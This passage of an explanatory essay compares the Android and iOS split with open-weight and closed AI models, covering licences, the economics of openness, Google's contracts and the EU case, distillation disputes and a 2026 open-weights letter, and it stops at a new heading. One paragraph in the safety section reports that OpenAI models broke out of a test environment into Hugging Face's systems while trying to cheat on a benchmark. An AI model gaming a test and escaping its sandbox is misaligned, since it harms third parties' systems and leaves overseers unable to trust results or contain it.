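# Android, iOS and the competition between open-weight and closed AI models

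## What is being compared?

Android and iOS are the operating systems on nearly all of the world's smartphones. Google publishes Android's source code and lets rival manufacturers build phones with it. Apple makes iOS for its own phones and doesn't license it to anyone. AI developers have split in a way that looks similar. Some, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, publish models that anyone can download and run, while others, such as Anthropic, keep their models on computers they control and sell access. Executives, bank analysts and journalists have based forecasts on this resemblance. How far to trust those forecasts depends on which parts of the two industries are alike.

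### Two ways of organising a phone

An operating system is the software between a phone's hardware and its programs. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated both Android and iOS in 2025. According to its *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Apple's Mobile Platform* (2025), the operating system controls the look of the screens, the phone's speed and security, and which programs can run. An app written for iOS does not run on Android, so a developer who wants to reach both sets of users has to write for both. Each system is a *platform*, a product that other firms build on and that connects groups who need each other, in this case phone users and app developers.

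Apple controls the iPhone's hardware, operating system and app store. It announced the phone on 9 January 2007 and began selling it on 29 June in its 164 American stores, according to Apple (2007). Apple sold more than one billion iPhones over the following decade, according to its *iPhone at ten* (2017). Every iPhone comes with iOS installed. The CMA found that British users can install apps written for the iPhone only through Apple's App Store. Apple reviews each app and update against its own guidelines, and it takes a commission on digital goods sold inside apps. But the CMA calculated that devices brought in 75% of Apple's £308 billion revenue in the financial year to September 2024, and services almost all the rest.

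Android began as a small company that Google bought in 2005. On 5 November 2007, Google and 33 other firms, including the phone makers Samsung, HTC, LG and Motorola, announced that they would develop the Android operating system together. The Open Handset Alliance's *Industry Leaders Announce Open Platform for Mobile Devices* (2007) promised an open-source licence that would let manufacturers and network operators customise the system freely. The press had been speculating about a single "Google Phone", but Eric Schmidt, who then ran Google, said the software would power "thousands of different phone models". HTC made the first one, which came out in 2008. Schmidt's forecast proved correct, as Google's *CMA assessment of mobile ecosystems* reports over 24,000 models from more than 1,300 manufacturers.

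Google publishes part of Android as the Android Open Source Project (AOSP). Anyone can build devices with it, including competitors, as Google's competition director stressed when the CMA ruled against the company (Bethell (2025), in *The CMA’s designation of Google’s mobile ecosystem*). But AOSP leaves out much of what buyers expect from an Android phone. The Play Store, Gmail, Maps and YouTube belong to a proprietary package called Google Mobile Services. A manufacturer that wants this package, or just the Android name, has to sign agreements with Google, which the CMA's *Overview of Google’s agreements with OEMs and MNOs* (2025) describes (OEMs are phone makers and MNOs are network operators). Some firms do without the package. Amazon built Fire OS from the published code, and phone makers in mainland China sell versions with no Google services. A version developed separately from the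 original is called a *fork*.

### What an AI developer publishes

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, and a comparatively short program that uses them. The developer starts with random weights and uses computers to adjust them on an enormous quantity of text until the model predicts text well. Further training then enables the model to answer questions or write software. The finished weights determine how the model behaves.

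The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, labels a model according to which of three components its users can get: the training data, the weights, and the code that prepared the data and ran the training (*Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*, 2026). Users of a *closed model*, such as Claude or GPT, get none of these. They reach the model through an app or by sending requests from their own programs to a paid interface (an API). Users of an *open-weight model* get the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and DeepSeek's models in this class.

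An open-source model must come with its code as well as its weights, and with either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer assembled it. Few developers release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the definition requires. Most fully open models come from research groups. Lambert's examples include the OLMo family, which he helped build at the institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the group EleutherAI.

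With the weights alone, outsiders can run a model and train it further on their own data, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or trace an odd answer to the training data that produced it. The Open Source Initiative gives an example of research that needs every component, in which researchers inserted new information into OLMo's training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. Android is more open than open-weight models in this respect, since a phone maker can read and recompile every line of AOSP. But AOSP without Google's services lacks much of what people buy an Android phone for, which makes Android less open in practical use. A weights file holds everything the model learned, so anyone's copy should answer as well as the developer's.

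A downloadable model may still come with conditions on its use. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which permits almost anything. According to Lambert's summary, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, a July 2026 model, requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue. Courts have tested few of these terms.

People who download weights often change them. A *derivative model* is made by training an existing model further, merging it with another or compressing it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in a September 2025 speech that Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives (English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*).

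Others never download the file and instead pay an *inference provider*, a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells the output (inference means running a finished model). Most users have little choice with the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it impractical to run locally, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the industry analyst firm RedMonk. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, roughly a hundred times the memory of a good phone.

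### The two industries side by side

The usual comparison pairs Android with open-weight models and iOS with closed ones. The last column marks where the pairing fails.

| | Android | iOS | Open-weight models | Closed models | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the core | Google | Apple | Many rival developers, each with its own model | Several rival developers, each with its own model | No: phones have one main published core, AI has many |
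| Who adapts it | Phone makers, and anyone else who takes the code | Apple | Anyone with the hardware to train it further | Mainly the developer | Yes |
| Who distributes it | Phone makers, on the phones they sell | Apple, on its own phones | Download sites and inference providers | Mainly the developer, through an app or paid interface | Roughly |
| Who pays | Phone buyers, and advertisers who pay Google | Phone buyers, and app sellers through commission | Whoever runs the model, or an inference provider's customers | Subscribers, and customers billed by use | No: AI users pay for running the model |
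| Who can change it after release | Google changes the code; phone makers update phones already sold | Apple | Whoever holds a copy; the developer cannot alter it | The developer, for all users | Only for iOS and closed models |
| What one more use costs | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Computing time | Computing time | No |
| What outsiders can copy without asking | AOSP, but not Google's services | Nothing | The weights, within the licence | Nothing | Yes, apart from Google's services |

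The comparison is weakest on cost. The owner of an Android phone has already paid for the processor, and running the operating system uses little battery. Google spends next to nothing when one more person unlocks a phone. A language model writes its answer a fragment of a word at a time, and the computer has to run a new calculation through the weights for each one, so somebody pays for chips and electricity with every answer. The Open Source Initiative points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves pay only for electricity and hardware, but these are expensive for a model the size of Kimi K3. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% of 1,411 developers named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, the most common answer.

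So even when a developer gives away a model's weights, using the model costs money. A manufacturer could put AOSP on a million phones at almost no further cost for the software, but a company that downloads Kimi K3 saves the cost of training it and still has to pay for every answer. K3 is cheap for what it does, but RedMonk still put the price of using it at roughly half that of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8.

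Small models that run on a phone are the exception, because one more use costs about as little as one more use of Android. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model stored on the handset. The phone comparison fits such models rather well. Most of the public argument, however, is about the giant open-weight models that compete directly with the leading closed ones, and the comparison fits those worst.

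Android phones descend from one body of code that one company maintains. Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi are separate products of rival firms, so "open AI models" is a category rather than a single product like Android. Some companies also release both open and closed models. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss in 2025 and continued to sell closed GPT models. Of the 96 models that RedMonk was tracking in September 2026, 51% were open in some way, and several developers had switched between open and closed releases from one version to another. Apple has never made such a switch with iOS. A phrase like "the Apple of AI" can therefore describe a particular model at a particular time, but it does not describe a company very well.

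### Who draws the comparison, and what they infer from it

The plainest version of the comparison comes from Alibaba. According to the Geopolitechs transcript, Wu told the company's cloud conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025 that Qwen had chosen openness, "aiming to become the 'Android' of the AI era". TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025), which draws on a Chinese newspaper, has the same phrase. Alibaba's own English account (2025) quotes a blander line from Wu about shaping Qwen into the "operating system of the AI era".

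Wu seems to have meant the comparison fairly literally. In the speech, Wu predicts that large models will replace today's operating systems, natural language will become the programming language, and agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) will replace apps. Wu infers that open models will create far more value than closed ones and reach far more uses. This openness does not extend to the computing, which Wu expects only five or six cloud platforms in the world will be able to supply, and Wu intends Alibaba's to be one of them. The speech is weak evidence about the future, since it describes what a seller hopes will happen. RedMonk notes that a year later Alibaba put the largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a licence that restricts commercial use.

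Adrian Cox, a Deutsche Bank analyst with less of a stake, reaches a different conclusion. In a July 2026 note, reported for Fortune in *The war between competing AI models* (Ma, 2026), he writes that the "most likely outcome is a combination of the two", as with smartphones, where Apple's controlled premium system coexists with a larger and more customisable one. Open models would hold down the prices of closed ones, and closed models would continue to set the standard for quality and safety. Cox also recalls the contest between VHS and Betamax, two incompatible videocassette formats of the late 1970s and early 1980s. Betamax had the better reputation as technology, but VHS won because its maker, JVC, licensed it broadly and a self-reinforcing ecosystem grew up around it. By that precedent, open AI could win outright without being the best if it were good enough, cheap and widely available,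 but Cox does not expect this.

This argument is incomplete, because Android was broadly licensed, as VHS was, and yet it did not drive Apple out. Broad licensing alone therefore cannot decide such a contest. Something else kept Apple in business, and Cox's forecast holds only if closed AI developers have the same thing or a substitute for it.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, agreed that the world needs both kinds of model. Nvidia sells chips to developers of both, so Huang loses no business by saying so. Huang also posted an open letter in defence of open weights, which Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed. By RedMonk's count, it had 235 corporate signatories within the week. The letter cites the open-source software of the 1980s as a precedent for a shared foundation on which competing firms could build.

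*Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win* (Lorica, 2026) compares AI models to server operating systems. Linux, which is free, displaced the commercial system Solaris. Lorica, who admits to a bias toward open source, suspects that something similar will happen with AI models, again because open models need only be good enough.

The contests over cassettes and servers each ended with a loser, while the one over phones ended with two survivors, so a writer can find a precedent for either outcome. The likeness between open-weight models and Android is not enough to show which precedent applies. Deciding that requires knowing why the phone market turned out as it did and looking for the same causes in AI.

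The comparison raises four questions. The first is how many suppliers will survive, since phone buyers once had a wider choice of systems and now have, in practice, two. The second is whether open models will fragment, since a firm that is free to change a platform can also make its version incompatible with everyone else's. The third is how quickly safety fixes reach users, and whether they reach everyone, when there are over a thousand manufacturers between Google and Android users and any number of strangers may hold copies of a model's weights. The fourth is who decides what the technology may be used for. Apple decides much of this for the iPhone when it reviews apps, but it is much less obvious who decides for a model on a stranger's computer.

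## Why do companies give a platform away, and when do they close it again?

People use printers and ink together, so cheaper printers mean more ink sales. Economists call such products complements. A company that sells ink can profit from giving printers away if it earns more on the extra ink than it spends on the printers. It also needs some control over the ink supply, because otherwise another company could sell ink to everyone who took a free printer. Companies that give software away usually follow the same reasoning. One would expect them to give away less when doing so becomes expensive or when competitors collect the profit.

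### How Android protects Google's search business

Google gave Android away to expand and protect its search advertising business. More smartphones meant more searches, but whoever controlled the operating system could have sent users to another search engine or charged Google for access to them. Giving away a good operating system made it hard for anyone else to gain that control.

In 2011 the venture capitalist Bill Gurley called Android a moat around Google's castle, the search business. According to the extract in the Interconnects newsletter article *What comes next with open models*, he thought Google did not plan to profit from Android itself. Google wanted to make every layer between itself and the consumer "free (or even less than free)", and it paid phone makers to use Android under contracts that also steered people towards its search engine. Gurley thought Google could afford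 this because software has no variable costs.

Google did not open search and advertising, the business that paid for all this. In a 2009 memo, the Google executive Jonathan Rosenberg praised open systems for making companies compete on the merits of their products, but he made an exception for search and advertising, where publishing the code "would actually hurt users". Gurley mocked the exception. The reason may have been sincere, since spammers would have wanted to read Google's ranking code, but a company that cared only about profit would have made the same exception.

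### What AI developers have to sell

Nvidia sells chips, and wider use of AI means more chip sales, as Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune. Open weights also help Nvidia compete with Google and Amazon, which have designed their own chips, the TPU and Trainium. Companies that download weights often run them on their own machines or on smaller clouds, and those buyers have no in-house chip to use instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, sees a defensive motive as well, since if many firms train and run models, none of them may become strong enough to develop its own chips.

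Nvidia also releases its own models, such as Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026. It would have less reason to do so if open models ran equally well on competitors' chips, or if other developers released enough good models without its help.

Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges companies to run them on its cloud. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Alibaba as its main example of an open developer with something to sell. But any other cloud can run the published weights too, so Alibaba has little control over who profits from hosting them. Dozens of companies host open-weight models, generally for less than a tenth of what the leading closed models cost per token (a word or fragment of a word), according to Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up*. If those companies earn more from Qwen than Alibaba does, Alibaba has good reason to keep its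 best models on its own servers.

Meta sells advertising on its social networks and uses language models to support that business, so it gains if models become cheap and no supplier can dictate terms to it. This is the usual explanation for why Meta published the weights of Llama. Interconnects doubts that a company can keep releasing models this way when developing them costs billions of dollars. Meta would probably stop if training cost more than it saved, or if it decided to sell access to the model.

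Start-ups such as DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot have no older business to protect, and a free model is mainly advertising for them. According to Interconnects, one good release can win a developer many users without a sales force or a marketing campaign. DeepSeek's R1 did this so well in early 2025 that many other companies adopted the strategy. Moonshot and Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, now sell subscriptions for programmers. Demand is high even though the models are open, because most people would rather pay for a cheap service than work out how to run a giant model. But a start-up needs publicity most at the beginning. Once it has customers, competitors that host its weights take revenue it could have earned.

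### A model of openness over time

The printer example explains why a company might open a product and later close it, but not why it might want to be very open, then less open, then more open again. Xu and colleagues use a game with three firms and two periods to show how this could happen.

The incumbent is a developer that already has a model. The deployer is a company, such as the maker of a coding assistant, that adapts a developer's model into a product. The entrant is a second developer, whose model arrives only in the second period. Openness means anything that makes a model easier to adapt, from good documentation to downloadable weights, so the incumbent can choose any degree of it up to a maximum.

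In the first period the incumbent sets its openness, η, and charges either a high or a low fee, w, for each unit of use. The deployer then decides how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model. This costs cQ²/(1 + η), where c is a constant, so openness makes the work cheaper. More effort makes a better product, which people use more, and in this game effort, quality and use are all equal. The deployer earns θ per unit of use and pays the fee out of it, so its most profitable level of effort is (1 + η)(θ − w)/(2c). More openness or a lower fee therefore leads to more adaptation and more use.

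While its product is in use, the deployer learns how the incumbent's model behaves and where it fails, which makes that model cheaper to adapt in the second period. The strength of this learning is k. The material that the incumbent published also makes the entrant's model cheaper to adapt, because the deployer can reuse tools and configurations. In the second period both developers charge the low fee and open fully, since they face no later competition. The deployer's choice then depends only on its adaptation cost, which is divided by 1 + kQ if it stays with the incumbent and by 1 + η if it switches to the entrant. It stays when kQ is at least as large as η, meaning that its experience saves it at least as much as the published material would.

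The incumbent has three strategies worth considering:

- *Harvest*: open fully, charge the high fee, and let the deployer leave in the second period.
- *Defend*: keep the high fee, but restrict openness just enough that the deployer stays.
- *Dominate*: charge the low fee, so that heavy use builds up experience, and open as far as possible without losing the deployer.

When learning is weak, the incumbent could keep the deployer only by publishing almost nothing. That would cost too much revenue now, so it chooses Harvest. When learning is somewhat stronger, the deployer becomes worth keeping, so the incumbent switches to Defend and cuts its openness sharply. When learning is stronger still, experience ties the deployer to the model so closely that the incumbent can publish a great deal without losing the deployer, and it switches to Dominate.

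Xu and colleagues illustrate this with θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5. Under their formulas, the incumbent switches to Defend at a k of about 0.19, and openness falls from 1.5 to 0.32. Openness rises to 0.42 as k approaches 0.24, then jumps to 1.14 when the incumbent switches to Dominate.

If a law requires full openness, an incumbent that chose Harvest already complies, and one that chose Defend has to publish more at the same fee, which raises total welfare (the firms' profits plus the benefit to users). If the incumbent chose Dominate, full openness makes the entrant's model so easy to adopt that the incumbent will lose the deployer whatever it does. It no longer has a reason to charge the low fee, so it charges the high one, and the deployer may adapt the model less than it would have without the law. In the second period the deployer gains, because the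 entrant's model is easier to adapt. If the first-period loss is larger than the second-period gain, the law lowers welfare, which Xu and colleagues call an *openness trap*.

In their example, the trap is small. When k is 0.26, the law reduces first-period effort from 5.4 to 3.1, raises second-period effort from 13.6 to 14.1, and lowers total welfare by about 3%. The trap occurs only when k is between roughly 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the model's range. At lower values of k, the law either raises welfare or leaves it unchanged. The model shows that a mandate can backfire, but it gives no reason to expect that one usually would.

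The trap also depends on the assumption that the deployer's experience with one model is no use with another. When Xu and colleagues let part of the experience carry over, the incumbent finds it harder to keep the deployer, and the trap can disappear. How much carries over probably varies. They contrast a coding assistant built closely around one family of models with a standardised workflow that accepts any model. To measure it, they propose taking teams with different amounts of practice on one model, giving them new tasks on both that model and a rival, and comparing the costs.

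The model is also hard to apply to open weights because it assumes the incumbent controls the price of using its AI model. Harvest combines full openness with a high fee, but if anyone could download the weights and host them freely, competitors would undercut that fee. This helps explain why Moonshot requires larger sellers of access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement, which gives it back some control over the price.

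### Android's code comes out less often

Google cannot take back the Android code it has published, because the Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone keep using and changing it without paying. But the licence does not require Google to publish the next version by any particular date, or at all, and Google has become slower to release new code.

In 2025 Google moved Android's development to private branches, so outsiders now see most new code only when Google releases it. In January 2026 Google announced that it would release code to the Android Open Source Project twice a year, in the second and fourth quarters, instead of with each quarterly version. Until then it had typically published the source within days of updating its own Pixel phones, according to Android Authority's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026).

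Google said the new schedule would make the platform more stable and suit the way its engineers now work, with everyone contributing to one main line of code kept ready for release. A spokesperson added that the schedule would save Google from managing many branches, and that the company's commitment to AOSP had not changed. Google also said it would keep publishing security patches every month.

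On the Linux news site LWN, one reader responded to an item of the same title (2026) by changing the open-source motto "release early, release often" to "Release late, release seldom". Another reader called the move to two source releases a year "basically a nothingburger", because Google published Android's source about once a year for most of its history, held back the Honeycomb version for a year, and had followed the quarterly schedule for less than two years. By this reader's account, two releases a year is still more than the long-run average. The delay mostly affects independent versions of Android such as GrapheneOS and LineageOS, which will get some updates three months later than before.

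The second reader is more convincing about frequency, but the move to private branches matters more than the schedule because it gives developers outside Google less chance to see a change coming or object to it. The move is also what we would expect from a company that no longer needs to recruit phone makers. Google published Android to win them over, and it succeeded long ago. But Google's engineering reasons would have led to the same decision, so we cannot tell from the decision alone which motive was stronger.

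### Which AI developers have changed course

AI developers have moved in both directions, and faster than Google did.

| Developer | What changed in 2025 and 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Released gpt-oss with open weights in August 2025; kept its flagship models closed | More open |
| Meta | Released Muse Spark in April 2026 through its own apps and an API, without weights | Closed |
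| Alibaba | Released more models first, or only, through its API | Less open |
| Moonshot | Required very large users of Kimi K2.6 to display its name; released Kimi K3 as a service before its weights | Slightly less open |
| Mistral | Put varying conditions on commercial use | Less open |
| DeepSeek | Adopted a more permissive licence | More open |

Meta's change is the most striking. It made Llama's weights widely available through 2025, but on 8 April 2026 it introduced a model that nobody outside the company could download. Xu and colleagues take these facts from Meta's announcement. Alderson notes that Meta has dropped open weights only "so far", so this could be a pause. Either way, Meta had begun to offer its model through a paid type of channel, which is one of the conditions under which one would expect a company to stop giving its model away.

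Moonshot's delay was much shorter. Kimi K3 went online on 15 July 2026, and The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) gave 27 July as the expected date of the public release. For those twelve days nobody else could sell access to the model. A longer delay would work somewhat like a drug patent, giving the developer a period of exclusive sales before other companies could offer the same model.

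Alderson sees a general trend towards closing, and worries that closed developers could raise their prices if it continued. The evidence for the trend is mixed. A company that must display Kimi's name can still download Kimi, but nobody can download Muse Spark, so the two cases should hardly be counted together. OpenAI and DeepSeek became more open. These cases also do not confirm the rise and fall in the model of Xu and colleagues, who warn that differences in capability or marketing could produce the same pattern.

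### Who pays for the next model?

Android's programmers add to existing code, and Google's search profits easily cover their salaries. Developing open-weight AI models costs more, and the cost recurs. Old weights still work, but they fall behind the best closed models, and the developer has to pay for another round of training to catch up.

Artzi considers this the main difference from open-source software. Volunteers and companies can build such software by donating little more than their time, but training a model also takes hardware and energy, which someone has to buy. Interconnects expects developers of large open models to run short of money and consolidate until only the best few remain. It recommends that the others build small models for one to three tasks, which could be ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper than the leading closed models. The closed models could then use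 these as tools, making open and closed models complements.

In early 2026 Interconnects also predicted that the gap between open and closed models, which it estimated at six to eighteen months, would probably grow. That forecast did badly. In July, Kimi K3 took third place on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to a report that Xu and colleagues cite. So a shortage of money has not yet held back the best open models. Part of the reason may be Chinese industrial policy, though Artzi stresses that outsiders can only guess how much state support the developers receive. American companies may also be covering some of the cost against their will.

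### The dispute over distillation

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions and uses its answers as training examples. This can save much of the work of producing good examples from scratch.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, and of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which was too short a gap to build a leading model (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The timing is a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 from Fable's answers, but it does not rule out a short final round of training on them. Researchers also complained that the accusers had shown no evidence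 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

The accusation grew on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, in violation of the American companies' terms of use and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they consider it the core of these companies' development and say it has made training much faster and cheaper. They call DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for a training run misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

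Some details are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, and R1 had been available since January. Later versions of V3 might explain why those models are listed, but not the dates. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gave away under a permissive licence. None of this refutes the main accusation, but it is a reason to want to see the evidence.

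China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Four of the companies did not immediately respond to questions. The commerce ministry's response was more a defence of distillation than a denial that it happened. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a common and neutral practice, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

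The strongest independent evidence came in November from Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. It also noted that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere. It seems safe to conclude that distillation is widespread in China. It is much less certain how much of Kimi's or Qwen's quality comes from it, and Interconnects thinks it helps only "a bit".

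If distillation contributes a lot to open models, their future depends on closed developers continuing to pay for research and failing to protect the results. Closed developers would then have good reason to improve their protections, and the agencies advise them to detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive.

### The letter of July 2026

Nvidia and 24 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July, a few days after the accusation against Moonshot and, according to Tom's Hardware, four days after reports that the Trump administration was reconsidering a ban on Chinese models. The signatories do not mention China. They ask the American government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, and to invest in shared datasets and tests.

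Their economic argument is that open weights let an organisation use a cheap model for ordinary work and save the expensive ones for hard problems. They also argue that competition would spread to chips, clouds and applications, and that customers could avoid dependence on a single supplier. Customers who hold the weights cannot lose access to the model, but the experience that Xu and colleagues describe may still make it hard for them to switch to another.

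On safety, the signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects that nobody can revoke or update the weights of a dangerous model after release, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The signatories answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail. OpenAI's had done so that month, when they broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. The incident shows that a developer can lose control of a model without publishing it, but not that publishing the weights of such a model would have been safer.

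The signatories also defend distillation. They want the government to use targeted laws and contracts against unlawful extraction from closed models, rather than broadly limit the technique. Tom's Hardware notes that the passage on distillation is the only one not about open weights. It is probably there because several signatories build on open models, and a crackdown on distillation could affect the Chinese ones.

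Most of the original signatories stood to gain from open weights. They included sellers of chips, servers, cloud services and business software, as well as start-up investors and five developers that had published weights. Artzi finds self-interest on every side of the debate, including among academics, who need open models for research, and at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose valuations open models threaten.

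But this simple kind of self-interest does not explain all the signatures. OpenAI had signed by the day after the letter was published, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). By 3 August, the list in Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 names, including Google and Amazon but not Anthropic. Google and OpenAI earn money from closed models, but they could sign easily because the letter does not commit signatories to publishing anything. A signature is therefore poor evidence that a company will release its next model. Meta, for example, signed three months after it had launched Muse Spark without the weights.

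## How do contracts and default settings steer what people use?

Google gave Android to independent phone makers under an open-source licence that did not require them to send any searches to Google. A maker could have taken the code, installed Microsoft's Bing and shared the advertising revenue with Microsoft. Google prevented this with contracts covering its proprietary products, above all the Play Store.

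The contracts determined what was on a phone when it was sold. Buyers could still download a rival's search app in a minute or two, so the contracts helped Google only if most people kept what came with the phone. The European case against Google took more than thirteen years, and much of the argument was about whether most people did so.

### What the phone makers signed

Under its *distribution agreements*, Google licensed the Play Store to a phone maker only if the maker also preinstalled the Google Search app and, from August 2012, the Chrome browser, which used Google as its default search engine. Few makers could refuse these terms. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018) reports that makers called the Play Store a "must-have" because buyers expect it and cannot lawfully download it themselves. More than 90% of the apps downloaded to Android devices came from the Play Store. Makers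 could still add a rival's search app or browser alongside Google's.

Google would not sign a distribution agreement with a device maker until the maker had signed an *anti-fragmentation agreement*. This second agreement required every device the maker sold with Android or a fork of Android, including phones without Google apps, to meet Google's compatibility standard and pass a series of tests. A maker that wanted the Play Store on its main models therefore could not sell "even a single" phone with a fork that Google had not approved.

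Under optional *revenue-share agreements*, Google paid phone makers and network operators a percentage of its advertising revenue if they preinstalled no rival search service. Until March 2014, some of these agreements applied to a whole range of phones. Google gradually replaced them with agreements that applied device by device, which let a company preinstall a rival on one device and still be paid for the others. Between 2011 and 2016, the two kinds together covered more than half of the Google Android devices on sale in the European Economic Area (the EU and a few neighbours), according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026).

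The contracts reinforced each other. A distribution agreement allowed a phone maker to include a second search app, but a revenue-share agreement paid the maker not to.

### What one forked phone would cost its maker

Suppose a company sells 10 million Android phones a year and wants 200,000 of them to be a new model that runs a fork of Android, with a rival's search engine and none of Google's apps. The numbers are invented, but the conditions are from Google's contracts.

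Android's open-source licence permits the new model, but the anti-fragmentation agreement forbids it. If the company sold it anyway, it would risk losing the Play Store and Google's proprietary programming interfaces on its other 9.8 million phones. These interfaces are ready-made functions that outside developers build into their apps. Many apps malfunction without them, and fixing those apps is expensive. The gap between the interfaces and the basic published code widened throughout the years the European case covers, so breaking with Google became harder.

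The company could also lose its share of Google's revenue. Suppose Google paid €2 per phone under an agreement covering the whole range. If the company put a rival's search engine on one model, it would lose €2 on each of its 10 million phones, or €20 million. To make up that sum on the 200,000 phones of that model, the rival would have to pay €100 per phone. Under a device-by-device agreement, the company would lose only €400,000, and the rival could match Google by paying €2 per phone.

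The company would be risking its main business for an experiment with 2% of its phones. Real phone makers seem to have reasoned the same way. When Amazon sought manufacturers for devices running Fire OS, its Android fork, six of the largest makers refused, telling Amazon they feared a clear breach of their agreements with Google. A small maker with no Google licence could have agreed, but it would not have brought Amazon many customers. Fire OS might have failed anyway because it lacked the Play Store, and the European judges accepted that it could have had other problems.

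### The European case, from 2013 to 2026

FairSearch, an association of technology companies, complained to the European Commission in March 2013. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2015 and ruled on 18 July 2018 that Google had abused its dominant position. It fined Google €4.34 billion, a record at the time, and gave it 90 days to stop the abuse. Google replied that Android "has created more choice for everyone, not less", as Fortune (2018) reported.

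The Commission based the fine on Google's 2017 revenue from search advertising on Android devices in the European Economic Area. It took 11% of that revenue, multiplied it by the 7.52 years of the infringement, and added another 11% of the revenue as a deterrent. The formula implies that the revenue was about €4.6 billion, so the fine was slightly less than one year of it.

To show that Google was dominant, the European Commission had to explain why Apple did not count as a competitor. It argued that phone makers cannot license iOS, so those unhappy with Google's terms could not turn to Apple. Phone buyers could switch, but iPhones usually cost more, and switching meant losing their apps and learning a new system. Even if buyers did switch, Google would not have lost much, because Google Search was also the default on the iPhone.

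In September 2022 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld most of the decision but annulled the finding that the revenue-share agreements for whole ranges of phones were abusive. The court found that the Commission had overstated how much of the market the agreements covered, made four errors in its *as-efficient competitor test*, a calculation of whether a search engine as efficient as Google could have matched Google's payments, and denied Google an oral hearing about that calculation. The Commission failed to prove that these payments shut out rivals, although the example of the €100 phone shows how such payments could.

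The judges lowered the fine to €4.125 billion. They considered the contracts most harmful between August 2012 and March 2014, when all of them were in force and people were moving their searches from computers to phones. Cleary Gottlieb (2022), the law firm that had defended Google, counted the ruling as the third annulment that year to result from the Commission's insufficient rigour.

Google appealed, but on 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the reduced fine. It also held that revenue-share agreements could count as context, even if lawful, because they made preinstallation more harmful to rivals. Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026), in *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, expect the judgment to make such cases easier to bring. The Commission no longer has to show in every case that the conduct could exclude an equally efficient rival, and it need not reconstruct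 how the market would have developed without the contracts.

### Do people keep what is on the phone?

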